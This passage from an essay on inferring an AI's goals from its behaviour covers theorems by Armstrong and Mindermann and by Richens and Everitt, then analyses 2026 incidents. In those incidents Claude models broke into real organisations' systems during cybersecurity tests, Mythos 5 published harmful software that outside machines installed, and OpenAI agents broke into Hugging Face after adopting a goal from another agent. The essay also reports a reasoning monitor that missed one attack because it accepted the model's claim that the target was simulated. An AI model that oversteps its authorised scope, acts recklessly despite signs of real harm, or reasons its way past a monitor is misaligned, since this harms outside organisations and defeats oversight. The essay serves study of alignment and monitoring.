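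This seems to conflict with the hot mess conjecture, but the experiments used very different tasks. Choosing between two sentences takes a moment, and a model that ranks outcomes consistently this way can still act incoherently during hours of work. A forced choice may also make a habit of phrasing look like a preference. No study has yet shown that a model's answers about pairs of outcomes predict what it does over a long task with real consequences.

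### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a goal

All these measurements need an assumption about what the system is trying to do or how well it does it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that observing an agent's behaviour isn't enough to determine both. They describe an agent by a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Their first theorem states that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner.

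Suppose an AI agent can either keep a file or delete it, and it deletes the file. At least three descriptions fit:

| Reward for deleting | Reward for keeping | Planner | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward | It wanted to delete the file and succeeded |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | It wanted to keep the file and got it wrong |
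| 0 | 0 | Deletes the file whatever the rewards are | It wanted nothing |

More observations don't help. If the agent keeps the next file, one can reward keeping in that situation and write the same three descriptions again. The problem remains even when the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour probably wouldn't pick out the sensible one, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, who measured simplicity by description length, as Legg and Hutter did. Any reward function and planner that together produce the behaviour also describe it, so the pair can't be much shorter than the behaviour's shortest description. Each of the three descriptions in the table adds only a brief instruction to that shortest description, such as "reward whatever the agent does", so all three are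 about as short as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the sensible explanation to be longer because it needs extra information to separate what the person wants from the person's biases.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite, because changing the sign of every reward and making the planner seek the lowest reward leaves the behaviour the same and adds only a few bits to the description.

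As with universal intelligence, description length depends on the choice of programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. But they would already have to know which explanation is sensible to choose that language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine trying to learn human preferences needs some assumptions that it can't get from behaviour. People evidently share such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally.

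Levine describes a theorem that Jonathan Richens and Everitt published in 2024 about agents that keep making good decisions when someone changes their environment. An observer who knows such an agent's goal can work out its model of cause and effect by finding where its choices switch.

Consider an agent that chooses between two treatments for an illness that comes in two forms. Treatment A cures only the first form, and treatment B cures only the second. The experimenter sets the probability α that a patient has the first form, and the agent switches from B to A when α passes 0.25. If its goal is to cure as many patients as possible, the two treatments must seem equally good to it at that point:

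0.25 × a = 0.75 × b

Here a and b are the cure rates that the agent expects from A and B, so it must expect A to work three times as often as B. But an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal can't conclude this. An agent that thinks A and B are equally effective, but cares three times as much about patients with the first form, would switch at the same point, so the observer can't tell whether the agent has an unusual belief or an unusual value.

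Levine gives the example of a delivery drone whose map labels a motorway as the customer's address. The drone will set a pizza down in traffic, although its goal is friendly. A drone with a correct map and the goal of blocking the road could do the same.

People who investigate real systems are in a better position than the observer in these proofs, because they know how developers trained the system, can look for evidence inside it, and can change the information it has to see whether its actions change. These methods also depend on assumptions, but often reasonable ones. For example, a friendly drone that understands plain English should turn round when somebody tells it that the map is wrong.

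### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. The tests asked a model to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's computers. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

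At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. In September, it withdrew that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also added a fourth incident. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It now identified two faults, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

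The three incidents that Anthropic studied closely fit different explanations:

| Model | What it stated about its target | What happened when the evidence changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | It attacked much less often after clues that nobody had authorised this |
| Internal research model | Part of a copy of the internet | It stopped when it realised the target was real, but carried on in most reruns |
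| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Strong hints changed what it stated but not what it did |

Opus 4.7's behavior comes closest to an ordinary mistake, although the model almost never questioned its assumption before attacking what it believed was a real company.

The hardest case is Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public code repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The model could apparently recognise such evidence, so a simple inability to do so does not explain what it did.

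Anthropic then reran the model from a point just before it committed to its plan, adding more signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model stated that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the attack about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. If the model had attacked only because it mistakenly believed the target wasn't real, correcting that belief should have made attacks less frequent.

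But the model did take some account of what was real. When a message told the model outright that it was connected to the public internet, it never continued by the same route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three turns in between. It may have partly lost track of the instruction, as models sometimes do in long tasks.

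The theory of rational action gives another way to judge the model. When someone interrupted a replay to ask, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%. Suppose finishing the exercise has a value of 1 and harming a real outsider has a value of −H. At a probability of 5%, continuing has an expected value of 1 − 0.05H, which is positive only if H is below 20. A model that gave much more weight than that to harming outsiders should have stopped, even if it honestly believed it was probably in a simulation. When it was interrupted, the model was only opening an account, but it was doing so to prepare the attack.

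Judging the model by its specification gives a less useful answer. The error was that none of the instructions stated which systems the models could attack, so a model that broke into a stranger's computer to find the hidden information had not clearly departed from its written task.

Ranking these models by error-incoherence would also be misleading. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Treated as a single pass-or-fail test, this gives an error-incoherence of 0.2 for Mythos 5 and 0.7 for the newer models. The newer models would therefore look more incoherent because they took harmful actions less often. The comparison is uncertain anyway, since the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was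 simulated.

Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, tried to hide what they had done, or cooperated with other copies of themselves. It also found no single cause in the models' training. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as training went on, so the training probably did not reward it directly.

In another incident that July, which involved more coordination, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Levine notes that hundreds of them adopted this goal from another AI agent. Christiano considers this close to what an attempted takeover would look like, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to gain complete control. The incident is harder to describe as an accident, although a goal passed from one agent to another also differs from the fixed final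 goal of a paperclip maximiser.

The distinction between mistakes and wrong goals matters for monitoring. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that accepts a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistake. Cutting the tests off from the internet, as Anthropic had intended, would have prevented the break-ins whether the models were mistaken or pursuing wrong goals.
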